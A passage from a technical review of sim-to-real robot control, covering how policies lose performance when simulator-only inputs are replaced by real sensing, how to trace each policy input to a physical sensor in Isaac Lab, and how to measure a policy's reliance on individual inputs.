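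Fu and colleagues also tried the swap directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning in S1, so that perception errors wouldn't reduce the reward for a correct program. They then tested it with image-based perception in simulation and on a real Franka arm.

| Task and setting | Before training | After training on exact positions | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
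| Lifting, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stacking, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wiping, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lifting, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stacking, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

A model trained entirely on exact positions came within 8 percentage points of human-written programs on the real arm. Both used the same perception, so the comparison doesn't measure the model's own swap loss. Before training, the model often left out a step, such as moving to a cube's destination without first picking up the cube. Learning the right order of steps doesn't depend on where the positions come from. The programs also look up a position only a few times per task, so errors have far fewer chances to build up than in a walking policy.

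Both the model and the human-written programs did better at stacking on the real arm than in simulation, so the simulated test was the harder one here. Each task had only 25 real trials, but a rise from 44% to 76% is too large to be chance.

Perception errors can be large. In a separate set of tests, Fu and colleagues found that when a program queried the image software for the alphabet soup can, the software often outlined a can of tomato sauce instead. With the objects in rearranged positions, the robot put the soup in the basket in only one of 50 trials. Awkward grasps also contributed to the failures in those tests, so misidentification may not explain all 49. Adding a few millimetres of random noise to a simulator's exact positions would not reproduce this kind of mistake.

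Image-based perception also takes time. For cube stacking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, trials averaged 12.9 seconds with exact positions and 20.0 seconds without them.

Extra information can lower performance. When the models could revise their programs after seeing the results, adding raw camera images to the text output lowered their success, while giving them a written description of what had changed in the images raised it. An access experiment therefore measures both how much information a signal contains and how well a particular controller can use it.

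### A map that no car can see

Many driving policies trained in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, take a top-down map of the scene as input. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a map with 192 by 192 cells and 14 layers, which mark features such as the road, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The simulator draws the map without error in every direction, including behind obstacles, which no sensor on a car can do.

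Huang and colleagues built a substitute for the simulator's exact map using a single front camera. A neural network labels each part of the image, and a geometric calculation projects the labels onto the ground, which it assumes to be flat. This map has the same size and layers as the simulator's, so a policy accepts either without code changes. But on 200 matched frames, the road areas in the two maps had an overlap of 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. For lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 0.01. The camera map labelled 51% of its cells as road, against 31% in the exact map.

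They then gave the camera map to a policy called DriveVLM-RL, which had trained only on the exact map. Its success rate, the share of routes it finished without a collision or intervention, fell from 57% to 20%. The average distance it drove fell from 187 metres to 84. This is a true swap loss, since the policy and the form of its commands stayed the same. The loss of 37 points is approximate, because the 57% comes from an earlier paper's tests and varied by 15 points between three training runs.

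The average number of collisions per route was 0.20 with either map, so collision counts alone would not show any of the performance loss. Because a run ends at the first collision, about 23% of runs with the exact map and 60% with the camera map failed in some other way.

Retraining recovered part of the lost performance, but the comparison is complicated because Huang and colleagues first changed the policies' outputs from steering and throttle to a desired curvature and speed, which suit different vehicles better. With the new outputs, they trained three policies on the exact map, each with a different reward, and then continued the training on the camera map for another 500,000 steps.

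| Policy | Success, exact map | Success after retraining, camera map | Distance, exact map | Distance after retraining, camera map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 20% | 20% | 127 m | 70 m |
| VLM-RL | 37% | 20% | 138 m | 95 m |
| DriveVLM-RL | 37% | 27% | 118 m | 100 m |

DriveVLM-RL loses 10 points after retraining, much less than the 37 points it loses from the swap. But it also starts from a lower success rate, because the new outputs had already lowered it by 20 points. Each success rate in this table comes from 30 runs of one trained policy, so the drop from 37% to 27% is a drop from 11 successes to 8, which could easily be luck.

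ChatScene-SAC collided about as often per kilometre with the camera map as with the exact map (5.7 against 6.3 collisions). Its collisions per route fell by half, from 0.80 to 0.40, but it also drove only a little over half as far. All its failures with the exact map were collisions, whereas half of those with the camera map were for running red lights, as one would expect when the map puts almost no traffic lights in the right place.

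### Sensors in the wake and sensors on the body

Lacking a signal can greatly reduce a controller's performance even if the controller never had that signal. In *Active flow control for bluff body drag reduction using reinforcement learning with partial measurements*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a two-dimensional flow past a square body. Vortices shed behind the body add to its drag, and a learned controller tries to suppress them with two jets that blow and suck.

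A controller with sensors in the wake behind a body succeeded in reducing drag. Such sensors are easy to place in a simulation but awkward to mount on a vehicle, so Xia and colleagues trained another controller with pressure sensors on the body itself. It reduced drag by only about half as much.

Xia and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance without moving the sensors. Their improved controller also read its past measurements and actions, and it reduced drag about as much as the controller with wake sensors. They also changed the reward and the training algorithm, so memory may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, using body-mounted sensors did not have to halve performance.

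### Why hardware figures are scarce

In all these comparisons, the controller with the extra signal ran only in a simulator. No real street has an exact map, so nobody can measure how much worse a real van drives without one. A laboratory could make the comparison on a real robot arm, because motion-capture cameras can measure positions almost exactly, but only within a small area.

Engineers also have the least reason to try the untreated swap on a real machine, because they expect it to fail and the failure may damage something. Huang and colleagues ran only retrained policies on their full-size electric van, with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a safety driver. Other projects stop even earlier, when someone notices that an input has no source on the robot. Such problems are reported in a forum thread or a manual, as the missing velocity was for the small robot dog and the Go2, but seldom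 in a table of failed trials. Researchers may also prefer to publish the version that worked.

When a machine does fail, the cause is hard to isolate. On the van, the retrained VLM-RL policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials at a stop sign, and the safety driver had to intervene in 16. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 15 of 20 with the same camera map. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training. An exact map might also have improved VLM-RL's results, but no trial on a real road could test this.

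Moderate losses are also hard to detect in small samples. Suppose a controller succeeds 80% of the time with a signal and 70% without it. In 20 trials of each version, the expected difference is two successes, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large or make the version without the signal look better. Detecting a 10-point loss reliably would take around 300 trials of each version, which would take an afternoon in many simulators but weeks with a real van.

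Tasks on hardware are also often easier than tasks in simulation. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 75% to 90% of its trials on the van, compared with 27% in simulation. But the van drove slowly through short, isolated scenes on a single day, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the camera map worked better on a real road.

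## How is each input traced to a physical sensor?

An engineer audits a policy's inputs mostly by reading code, working out what will supply each one on the particular machine and recording the answer. It is better to find an input with no source before a hardware trial, because the cause of a failed trial is seldom clear.

Users of training software have to trace inputs to sensors themselves. In *Deployment of Isaac Lab trained rl agent to Jetson nano Orin*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, someone asked how to run a trained policy on a small onboard computer. The answer was that users have to make sure the real robot supplies the inputs from the simulation.

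A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List every number that the exported policy reads, in order.
2. Find the code that produces each number in training.
3. Find what will produce it on the machine. If the answer is a program, find out what that program reads, and continue until every branch ends.
4. Fill in a provenance record: source, unit, reference frame, rate, delay, error and behaviour on failure.
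5. Give a verdict: sensor, estimator, command, memory or no source.

A "no source" verdict doesn't prove that the policy will fail, because the policy may hardly use that input. Finding out how much the policy uses it takes a separate test.

Most of the difficulty is in following programs back to devices. Let S(x) be 1 if a quantity x has a source on the machine, and 0 if it has none. Device readings, commands, fixed constants and the policy's own past outputs all have S = 1. A quantity that only the simulator holds has S = 0. For anything that software computes,

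$$S(x) = \prod_{y \,\in\, \text{in}(x)} S(y)$$

where in(x) is the set of quantities that the software reads. (A filter also reads its own previous estimate, which the trace can skip.) The product is 1 only if every factor is 1. A Kalman filter for trunk velocity passes if it reads an IMU and joint encoders. It fails if it also needs to know which feet are on the ground and only the simulator can supply that.

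### Listing the numbers

The input list in a paper or a project's notes may be out of date, so the audit should start from the files saved with the trained policy. In Isaac Lab, these include a parameter file, `env.yaml`, which NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* explains for the Unitree H1 humanoid. The file lists the function that computes each input, the noise added in training, any limits, and a scale factor. The H1 policy takes 69 numbers as input. The first three are the trunk's exact linear velocity from `base_lin_vel`, plus random noise of up to 0.1 m/s.

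Isaac Lab can also export "IO descriptors", a file that describes a policy's inputs and outputs so that another program can run the policy without anyone retyping the settings. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* dates the feature to August 2025. Isaac Lab's *IO Descriptors 101* gives an example for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. In it, an input's entry lists the input's name, size, unit and axes, the number of past readings, and the path of the function that computes it.

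For joint readings, the file also lists the joints in order. ANYmal's list gives one joint for all four legs, then the next joint for all four legs, and so on, but a robot's own software might well go leg by leg. NVIDIA's deployment tutorial shows an ANYmal falling over because its joint commands were in the wrong order.

The entries in IO descriptors repeat the labels in Isaac Lab's source code, such as the type "RootState", and have no field for a device. They therefore help with the first two steps of the audit but not the third. A team could add the device name itself, since the annotation that generates an entry accepts arbitrary extra arguments. The export script could then reject any policy that has an input with no device named.

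The list may also be incomplete. In Isaac Lab's file of input functions, those for the robot's trunk, body parts and joints carry the annotation, but those under "Sensors", such as terrain heights, IMU readings and camera images, don't. An auditor should add up the sizes of all the entries and compare the total with the number of inputs the network accepts.

### Reading the code behind a label

A label can be wrong even when the function behind it works. Isaac Lab's `root_quat_w` returns the trunk's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers (w, x, y and z) that encode a rotation. The function's annotation gives their order as W, X, Y, Z, but its description gives x, y, z, w. An older version of the documentation, Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.envs.mdp*, puts w first in both places, so the order probably changed and the annotation was not updated.

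With w first, a robot that hasn't rotated has the orientation (1, 0, 0, 0). If the software takes the first number as x, the same four numbers represent half a turn about the x axis, which is the orientation of a robot on its back.

Units can cause similar trouble. Isaac Lab labels the direction of gravity in metres per second squared, which suggests a vector of length 9.81. RAI Institute's *Isaac Lab Framework*, the documentation for an export tool called Exploy, describes the same quantity as a projection of gravity's direction, which would have length one. Printing the vector's three components for a simulated robot that is standing still would show which length is correct.

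Some input names fit two different quantities. Isaac Lab has one function for joint angles and another for joint angles relative to a default pose, and a project can call either of them `joint_pos` in its input list. The H1's default knee angle is 0.79 radians, so using the wrong function makes the knee reading wrong by 45 degrees. The name `joint_effort` sounds like the output of a torque sensor, but the function returns the torque that the simulator applied.

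### Nineteen inputs on a robot arm

Isaac Lab's gear-insertion tutorial has a column for the real-world source of each input, which the IO descriptors lack. The policy takes 19 numbers as input and controls a UR10e, an industrial arm with six joints, to push a gear already in the gripper onto a shaft.

| Input | Numbers | Real-world source | Error added in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 6 | Robot controller | None |
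| Joint velocities | 6 | Robot controller | None |
| Position of the gear shaft | 3 | FoundationPose + RealSense depth | Up to 5 mm either way on each axis |
| Orientation of the gear shaft | 4 | FoundationPose + RealSense depth | None |

The first 12 inputs, the joint angles and velocities, are easy to trace. The arm's control computer gets the angles from encoders in the joints. *Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment*, an Isaac Lab tutorial for the same arm, lists the encoders as the source of both angles and velocities. Controllers usually calculate a joint's velocity from successive angles, so a strict auditor would call the six velocities estimates. This makes little difference here, because Isaac Lab's developers found that policies trained without noise on the joint readings work well on the real arm.

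The other seven need more attention. FoundationPose is a program that estimates an object's position and orientation from images. The sensor is the RealSense D435, a camera that records depth as well as colour. A second program, Segment Anything, can outline the object in the image first. FoundationPose then compares the image with a stored model of the object and calculates where the object is relative to the camera. The policy needs the position in a frame fixed to the robot, so other software has to convert it, which requires the camera's exact position.

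The verdict is therefore "estimator", and the estimate depends on both a camera and a stored measurement of how the camera is mounted. The mounting is easy to forget because it isn't listed in the source column. If the camera is 60 cm from the shaft and its recorded angle is wrong by half a degree, the shaft's estimated position is wrong by about 5 mm, which is the most error the training allowed for. Someone cleaning the camera could knock it out of position by that much without noticing.

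A provenance record for the shaft's position might start like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Estimator: FoundationPose, with images from a RealSense D435 and the stored position of the camera |
| Unit | Metres |
| Reference frame | The simulator's world frame in training; on the real arm, a frame fixed to its base |
| Rate | The policy acts about 30 times a second; the rate of new position estimates is still unknown |
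| Delay | Unknown until someone measures it on the arm |
| Error | Training covers up to 5 mm on each axis, constant within an attempt; the real error needs measuring |
| Behaviour on failure | Undecided: the gripper may hide the shaft just before insertion |

The unfinished entries are useful because each is a question that somebody should answer before the arm moves. The last one could change the verdict. If the software estimates the shaft's position once and then holds that value, the input is a stored estimate for most of the attempt, and it will be wrong if the shaft moves.

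The coordinate frame also needs its own line in the audit. In the reach tutorial, where the arm moves its hand to a target, the code generates the target in a frame called `base`. The software that draws the scene uses `base_link`, which is rotated 180 degrees from `base`. Coordinates that place a target 89 cm in front of the arm in one frame place it 89 cm behind the arm in the other.

The reach policy also reads 19 numbers. Twelve are joint readings, and the other seven are the position and orientation of the target, in the same layout as the gear shaft's, so checking the size of the input would not catch a mix-up between the two policies. The tutorial describes all 19 as proprioceptive, meaning that they come from the robot's own body, but the target is a command. If a person types it in, the trace ends there, but if a vision program chooses it, the trace continues to a camera.

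Once the trace is complete, an engineer can test part of it in the simulator. For another arm, the Rizon 4s, Isaac Lab provides a test scene that can replace the simulated shaft position and orientation with values recorded from the real cameras. If the simulated arm then moves toward the wrong side of the table, someone has probably mixed up a coordinate frame or the order of the numbers.

### A policy with 123 inputs and a robot with 23 joints

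Most policies don't come with a list of where each input comes from. In *Deploy Sim2Real unitree G1*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user was trying to make a Unitree G1 humanoid walk. The user calls it a "G1 23Dof", meaning it has 23 degrees of freedom, or motorised joints. The policy, trained in Isaac Lab, had 123 inputs. The user lists them by group and size, which is enough information to start an audit.

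| Input | Numbers | With a source on 23 joints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity of the trunk | 3 | 0 | No source, unless someone adds an estimator |
| Angular velocity of the trunk | 3 | 3 | Sensor (gyroscope) |
| Direction of gravity | 3 | 3 | Estimator (in the IMU) |
| Commanded velocity | 3 | 3 | Command |
| Joint angles | 37 | 23 | Sensor for 23, no source for 14 |
| Joint velocities | 37 | 23 | Sensor for 23, no source for 14 |
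| Previous actions | 37 | 23 | Memory, but 14 belong to absent motors |

The simulated robot evidently had 37 joints. If the real robot has 23, then 28 of the joint readings belong to joints it doesn't have. Together with the three velocities and the 14 actions, that makes 45 of the 123 inputs problematic.

The controller can store all 37 of the policy's outputs and feed them back at the next step, so by the rule above the 14 actions have a source. In training, each of these actions moved a joint and the policy could read the result, but on the real robot they move nothing. The record should therefore note which motor, if any, each stored action went to, as well as that the controller stored it.

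The thread doesn't list the missing joints. Two hands with seven joints each would account for the difference exactly, and the G1 comes in versions with hands. Aggarwal and Welleck used a simulated one with 43 degrees of freedom. Because the name "G1" doesn't specify the number of joints, an auditor should count them on the machine itself.

A network with 123 inputs won't run on fewer, so if the policy ran at all, the deployment software must have filled the missing inputs with something. Zeros might be fairly harmless for finger joints that stay still during training, provided that the policy reads angles relative to a default pose. The software also has to put the zeros in the right positions. If the 14 missing joints are scattered through the list and all the zeros go at the end, most of the real readings could go to the wrong inputs.

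None of this shows why the robot stood up but didn't walk. The only diagnosis in the thread is the user's guess that the policy lacked a sine and cosine for the timing of the legs. But the policy has no input for those, so if it walked in the simulator, it did so without them. The user doesn't say whether it did. The commanded velocity could have been zero, in which case standing still was correct. The joint gains or joint order could also have been wrong, or a separate routine could have made the robot stand up before the policy took over.

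In another thread, *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, a user's G1 policy worked in Isaac Lab but failed in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's more general simulator, even though the user had modified the inputs to match exactly. A simulator can supply every input, so a missing sensor can't have been the cause. Likewise, a policy that fails the audit can also fail on the robot for an unrelated reason.

Even so, a reasonable next step after the audit would be to train a policy on a 23-joint model without linear velocity. It would have 78 inputs, all with a source. If that policy also stood still, at least 45 inputs could be ruled out as the cause.

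### Inputs that the list hides

A list of input names and sizes can still omit things the policy depends on, so commands are worth checking. The H1's parameter file sets `heading_command: true`, which makes the training code compute the commanded turning speed by subtracting the robot's current heading from a target heading and multiplying the difference by 0.5. The policy receives only the turning speed, but that speed was calculated from the simulator's exact heading. A person with a joystick can supply a turning speed without knowing the heading, but a program that copies the training setup needs the robot's heading, and an estimate from a gyroscope alone drifts.

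Goal coordinates raise the same problem. A goal set "two metres ahead of the robot" is accurate at first, but the distance shrinks as the robot walks, so something has to measure how far it has walked.

The sine and cosine that the G1's owner had in mind are a gait clock, which indicates the part of the stride a walking policy should be in. They come from a counter in the controller's memory. The record still needs to include the counter's rate. If the counter advances by a fixed amount at every control step and the real controller runs at 45 steps a second instead of 50, the clock runs 10% slow.

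A contact flag is 1 when a foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Some robots detect contact with force sensors or switches in their feet. On others, software has to estimate it from the joints. In a simulator, the flag is exact. NVIDIA's *Physics-based sensors* groups Isaac Sim's simulated contact sensor and simulated IMU under the name "ground truth sensors".

Every input passes through normalisation constants, which are not themselves inputs. The reach policy's training settings turn on rescaling by average and standard deviation. The constants may be in the exported file or a separate one. Exploy includes the normalisation step in the export, so if the deployment software also normalises, the inputs are normalised twice. In the earlier example, the robot's speed in training averaged 0.8 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2. At that average speed, the network should receive 0, but normalising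 twice gives it −4.

A history buffer stores a few past readings, and each one has a real source only if the stored quantity does. If no device measures a velocity, five past values of it are five inputs with no source, even though the controller reads them from memory. The buffer also needs initial values for the first step, when there is no history. The simulator resets the buffer at the start of each run, and the real controller should do the same after a fall or a pause.

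Maps take the longest to trace. Isaac Lab's `height_scan` describes the height of the ground around the robot. It takes the height of a simulated sensor, subtracts the height of each point where a ray hits the ground, then subtracts 0.5 metres by default. On a real robot, a mapping program would build these heights from a depth camera or a laser scanner. As the robot moves, the program must line up new measurements with old ones, which requires an estimate of the robot's motion. This input therefore depends on at least two chains of software and devices. If the mapping program doesn't subtract the 0.5 metres, the ground appears half a metre from its true height.

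A policy can rely on conditions that aren't among its inputs. The gear policy relies on the gripper holding a gear, but none of its 19 input numbers would change if the gear fell out. Auditing the inputs alone can't reveal this, but whoever reads the code will probably notice it and should record it with the rest of the audit.

### Exporting the whole calculation

Much of what the list doesn't show is in the code around the network. NVIDIA's tool *LEAPP* exports the network together with this code, which includes normalisation, unit conversion and memory. An engineer marks where the inputs enter and the outputs leave, and LEAPP then records the calculation as it runs.

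According to Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP*, the export script loads the trained policy with a single simulated robot, adds the marks itself, and runs for five steps by default. It writes out the model, a text file describing it, and a diagram of how the numbers flow. The text file and the log contain the most useful items for an audit. NVIDIA's *API reference* calls an input with no connection to an earlier part of the calculation a "dangling input", and the real machine has to supply these. The text file also has a section called `feedback_flow` for values carried from one step to the next, such as the previous action, which get the verdict "memory". If the code declares a value as memory but never updates it, LEAPP treats it as an ordinary input, so a forgotten update shows up too.

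LEAPP also drops any input that has no path to the outputs, which can shorten the audit. An input that has a path but almost no effect on the outputs after training stays in the list.

The opposite error, a missing input, is harder to see. LEAPP can store values that don't change during the recording as constants, which is right for normalisation averages. But it can only follow calculations written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. If part of the code reads the simulator in some other way, the value at the moment of export might be stored as a constant, with no input shown for it. An auditor who knows from the training code that the policy reads a value such as the floor's friction should look for it in the diagram and find out why if it's missing.

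LEAPP lets engineers label what each input means, and its standard labels include `state/body/linear_velocity`. That label describes a role in the calculation, like "RootState" in the IO descriptors. No standard label identifies a device. Engineers can add their own fields, although NVIDIA warns that other software may not be able to interpret them. The file also stores a checksum of each exported model, which ties the audit to one exact version of the policy.

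After the export, LEAPP checks its own work. It feeds the inputs from the recorded run into the exported model and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. By default, a new output y′ passes if it is close enough to the recorded output y:

$$|y' - y| \le 10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\,|y|$$

Checking the exported model's outputs on recorded inputs catches conversion errors, wrong sizes and mistakes in how the memory works. It can't catch a missing sensor, because the recorded inputs came from the simulator. If the policy uses the trunk's exact velocity, the recording contains that velocity, and the exported model produces the right outputs even if the robot has no sensor to measure it.

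Isaac Lab can also rerun the exported policy in simulation without the training software. This tests the export better, but the simulator still supplies all the inputs. LEAPP has a function that fills every input with an array of random numbers of the right size, and the exported policy runs on those without an error message. Running on the robot's computer is therefore not evidence that a policy's inputs come from real sensors.

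### Separate keys for sensor data and simulator data

A one-time audit doesn't cover inputs added later, so it would be safer if the software blocked simulator-only signals from the controller's inputs. This is hard to enforce in Isaac Lab because each input function receives the whole simulated world as an argument and can return anything in it.

Aggarwal and Welleck run each simulation as a server, and a controller connects to it over a network with a key. A restricted key gives the controller only the information a real robot would have, while a privileged key adds the simulator's state. The same controller can run with either key, so it is simple to test for forbidden inputs. A policy that needs an object's exact position can't get it with a restricted key, so the problem appears in the first simulated run instead of on the robot.

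The separation is only as reliable as the decision about which side each signal belongs on. Making that decision for every signal is the same work as an audit, so a team could build its restricted interface directly from the audit's verdicts. The decision also depends on the robot. Aggarwal and Welleck's simulations let users swap one robot for another, and a restricted interface for their G1 with hands would include readings from all 43 joints, while a 23-joint G1 would need a shorter list.

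## How can one tell whether a policy relies on a particular input?

On a robot with 23 joints, 45 of the G1 policy's 123 inputs are a problem. The audit doesn't show whether the robot would walk without them, because an input list shows only what the network receives. After training, an input may have almost no effect on the commands, or a strong effect that occurs only rarely. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) describes a legged robot that still did well on most terrains with its front upper camera disabled, but struggled with high obstacles it had to climb.

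### What the policy needs and what the task needs

A trained policy may rely on an input that another policy could do the job without. To measure the trained policy's reliance, an engineer replaces one input with something else, leaves the network unchanged, and records the drop in average score, called the swap loss. The retraining loss is the drop in score when a new policy is trained without the input, so it helps show whether the task itself requires that input.

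A policy can depend heavily on an input that the task doesn't require. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) compares robot policies for tasks such as picking up objects and folding shirts. Policies that used both camera images and the robot's own joint or hand position succeeded in 0% of trials at unfamiliar heights and 6% at unfamiliar horizontal positions. Policies that used only images, from two wide-angle wrist cameras, succeeded in 85% and 64%. According to the paper, the extra input let the policies memorise the training movements.

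If a policy scores just as well with an input held at a constant, the task doesn't need that input, at least in the situations tested. The policy with that constant filled in is already a controller that works without the input.

### Two velocity readings on one cart

Testing inputs one at a time can go badly wrong when two of them carry the same information. Take the cart again, with u = −4x − 4v, and give it two accurate velocity readings, v₁ and v₂. Suppose that training has produced a controller that brakes according to

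$$v_{\text{used}} = \max(v_1, v_2, 0) + \min(v_1, v_2, 0)$$

which a small neural network can compute exactly. When both readings equal v, the result is v. When one of them is zero, the result is still v.

| What the controller receives | What the cart does, released 1 m from the target |
|---|---|
| Both readings correct | Settles on the target without overshooting |
| v₁ fixed at zero | Exactly the same |
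| v₂ fixed at zero | Exactly the same |
| Both fixed at zero | Swings 1 m to either side for ever |
| v₁ copied from a run that started on the opposite side | Overshoots by 30 cm, then settles |

An engineer who removed one reading at a time would find no loss of performance in either case and might conclude that the cart needs neither reading. Retraining without v₁ would also show no loss, since the new controller could use v₂.

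Testing the inputs together exposes the problem. A common way to share out the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the improvement each one brings. Let V be 1 if the cart settles and 0 if it doesn't. Then the credit for v₁ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(V(\{1\}) - V(\emptyset)\big) + \big(V(\{1,2\}) - V(\{2\})\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

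and v₂ gets the other half. Neither score is zero, although removing either input alone has no effect.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a similar example of a car that follows road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance, and one version of the car can work out the correct turn from either. At the second junction, it earns a return of 9 with either or both, and an average of 4 with neither, when it has to guess, so each gets a credit of 2.5. At the first junction, both turns lead to equally short routes, so the sign changes which way the car turns but not how far it travels. A test that measures only changes in action would find a dependence there with no practical consequence.

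### Constants and noise

The easiest test is to hold the input at a constant value. The engineer records the score over a few hundred simulated runs, then repeats them from the same starting states with the input fixed. If the score hardly changes, the policy performed about as well without that input in those runs, though perhaps only because another input compensated for it.

A large drop is harder to interpret. Beechey and colleagues point out that a policy has no reason to treat a placeholder as "unknown" unless its training taught it to. The robot may fall because the constant creates a combination of inputs that never came up in training, when it could have coped with losing the information. This exaggerates the policy's reliance on the input. Trying several constants helps, since a result that changes with the constant says as much about the constant as about the input. (Policies trained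 with randomly dropped inputs, as in *La-JEPA* (2026), have at least met the placeholder before.)

If the deployed software will itself supply the constant, however, the combination needs testing. An owner who plans to substitute zeros for the G1's missing finger joints should run the policy in simulation with those zeros. A user on NVIDIA's forum did something like this by accident, in *Deploying RL Stair-Climbing Policy from Isaac Lab to Isaac Sim*. A policy that had climbed stairs with a simulated terrain scan failed to climb them in another simulator without the scan. The user blames the missing scan, which is plausible, although the change of simulator could have altered other things too.

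Adding noise to an input measures how accurate the input has to be, which is a separate question from whether the policy relies on it. The engineer raises the noise step by step until the score drops. But slow errors can do far more harm than rapid ones. On the original cart, a constant velocity error of 0.14 m/s moves the cart nearly 900 times as far as rapid noise of the same size. An engineer who tried only rapid noise might conclude that the velocity input hardly matters, even though the cart never stops swinging without it. A noise test should therefore include a constant offset and a slow drift.

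The legged robot with the disabled camera shows the same limitation. Its success rate didn't fall when the researchers deleted points from its depth data or replaced them with random ones, even at levels beyond those used in training. Losing a whole viewpoint did hurt its performance on the few terrains where that view mattered.

### Values from another run

A third kind of replacement takes the input's values from a different run. Each value is still realistic on its own but no longer connected to the present situation. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman and colleagues (2025) did this with a policy that makes robots copy recorded movements of people and dogs. Their network computes two summaries of the movement to copy, one designed to capture rhythm and the other irregular variation. These summaries are internal signals rather than raw sensor readings, but the test works the same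 way. Heyrman and colleagues shuffled one or both summaries among 1,000 simulated robots at every control step.

| Shuffled signal | Joint error, humanoid | Joint error, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.204 rad | 0.105 rad |
| Rhythm | 0.204 rad | 0.147 rad |
| Irregular variation | 0.223 rad | 0.109 rad |
| Both | 0.222 rad | 0.153 rad |

The humanoid's policy makes almost no use of the rhythm summary, yet humanoid policies trained with that summary but not the other did nearly as well as policies trained with both (0.221 against 0.215 radians). A signal's usefulness on its own is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular trained policy uses it.

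The choice of score matters too. When Heyrman and colleagues shuffled both summaries on the four-legged robot, the joint error rose by 46%, but the share of runs without a failure also rose, from 90% to 99%. Perhaps a robot that no longer follows difficult movements falls less often. Someone who counted only falls would conclude that the policy works better without the information.

Swapping can also exaggerate reliance when inputs are correlated, because it can produce combinations that never occurred in training. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that reads both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, about whom it learned nothing. They also trained neural networks on data in which they knew the true weight of each of ten inputs. When two inputs had a correlation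 of 0.9, shuffling ranked both above three others with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. Many of a walking robot's inputs are correlated too. If the test swaps in the trunk velocity of a robot standing still while the legs are at full stride, it measures the policy's response to an impossible situation.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use a restricted swap. They predict the input from all the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, after rescaling the data so that the new values stay within the range of the old ones. For trunk velocity, this would shuffle only the part that can't be predicted from the leg and IMU readings. The result measures the information that no other input provides. On the cart with two velocity readings, each predicts the other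 perfectly, so nothing is left to shuffle and both would score zero. The restricted swap avoids impossible combinations, but because of cases like this, it still has to be run on groups of inputs as well as single ones.

In the cart's table, the swap and the constant gave opposite results for v₁, and both are correct. This controller tolerates a velocity sensor that fails by reading zero, but not one that reports a plausible but wrong speed. The right replacement depends on how the real input is likely to fail.

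### Scores from the network's gradients

All these tests need many simulated runs. A trained network's gradients measure how much each output changes when an input changes slightly, and software can compute them from a single recorded run. At a time when engineers mostly chose inputs by experience or by removing one at a time, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to rank the inputs of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*.

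They trained policies for trotting, bounding and getting up after a fall. The policies read 64 numbers of nine types: the position, linear velocity and angular velocity of the trunk, the direction of gravity, the angles, velocities and torques of the joints, and the positions and ground contact of the feet. Yu and colleagues scored each number with a method called integrated gradients. For one output F of the network, the score of input i is

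$$G_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\,\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \frac{\partial F\big(\hat{x} + \tfrac{k}{25}(x - \hat{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here x is the actual input and x̂ is a baseline, in this case all zeros. The calculation moves every input from zero to its actual value in 25 steps and adds up how much of the change in the command comes from input i. Yu and colleagues then combined the scores over the whole movement and expressed the score for each type of input as a share of the total.

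Four types of input accounted for about 80%: joint angles, the direction of gravity, and the trunk's linear and angular velocity. An IMU doesn't measure linear velocity, and Yu and colleagues assume that a real robot would estimate it from its leg motion and accelerometer.

They checked the ranking by training new policies. Policies given only the important inputs reached 94.7% of the full policies' performance for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding, averaged over several measures. Getting up needed only joint angles and gravity. Policies given only the five less important types of input reached 11.7% of the full policy's forward speed for trotting and 5.9% for bounding. For getting up, the best such policy did about as well as the others, but training succeeded far less often.

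The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing inputs, because the policies with fewer inputs also started training from hand-picked poses, while the full policies started from random ones. The trotting and bounding policies also read a gait clock, which Yu and colleagues left out of the ranking. When they included it, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of sensor reading. Its importance peaked around when feet touched or left the ground, so foot contact may have looked unimportant partly because the clock already supplied the timing. Yu and colleagues suggest that feedback about load on the feet could matter more if the clock responded to it.

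*HWC-Loco* (2025) later used similar scores on a humanoid. Its balance-recovery policy depended most on an encoding of the zero moment point, a point on the ground that indicates how stable the robot is, and second most on estimated velocity.

With a zero baseline, the score contains the factor x_i − 0, so an input close to zero gets a score close to zero, however strongly the policy would react to a change in that input. A robot walking straight ahead has almost no sideways velocity, so that input may rank near the bottom until somebody pushes the robot. On the original cart, velocity scores zero at the moment of release, although position and velocity each get exactly half the total over the whole run.

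### Running the whole loop again

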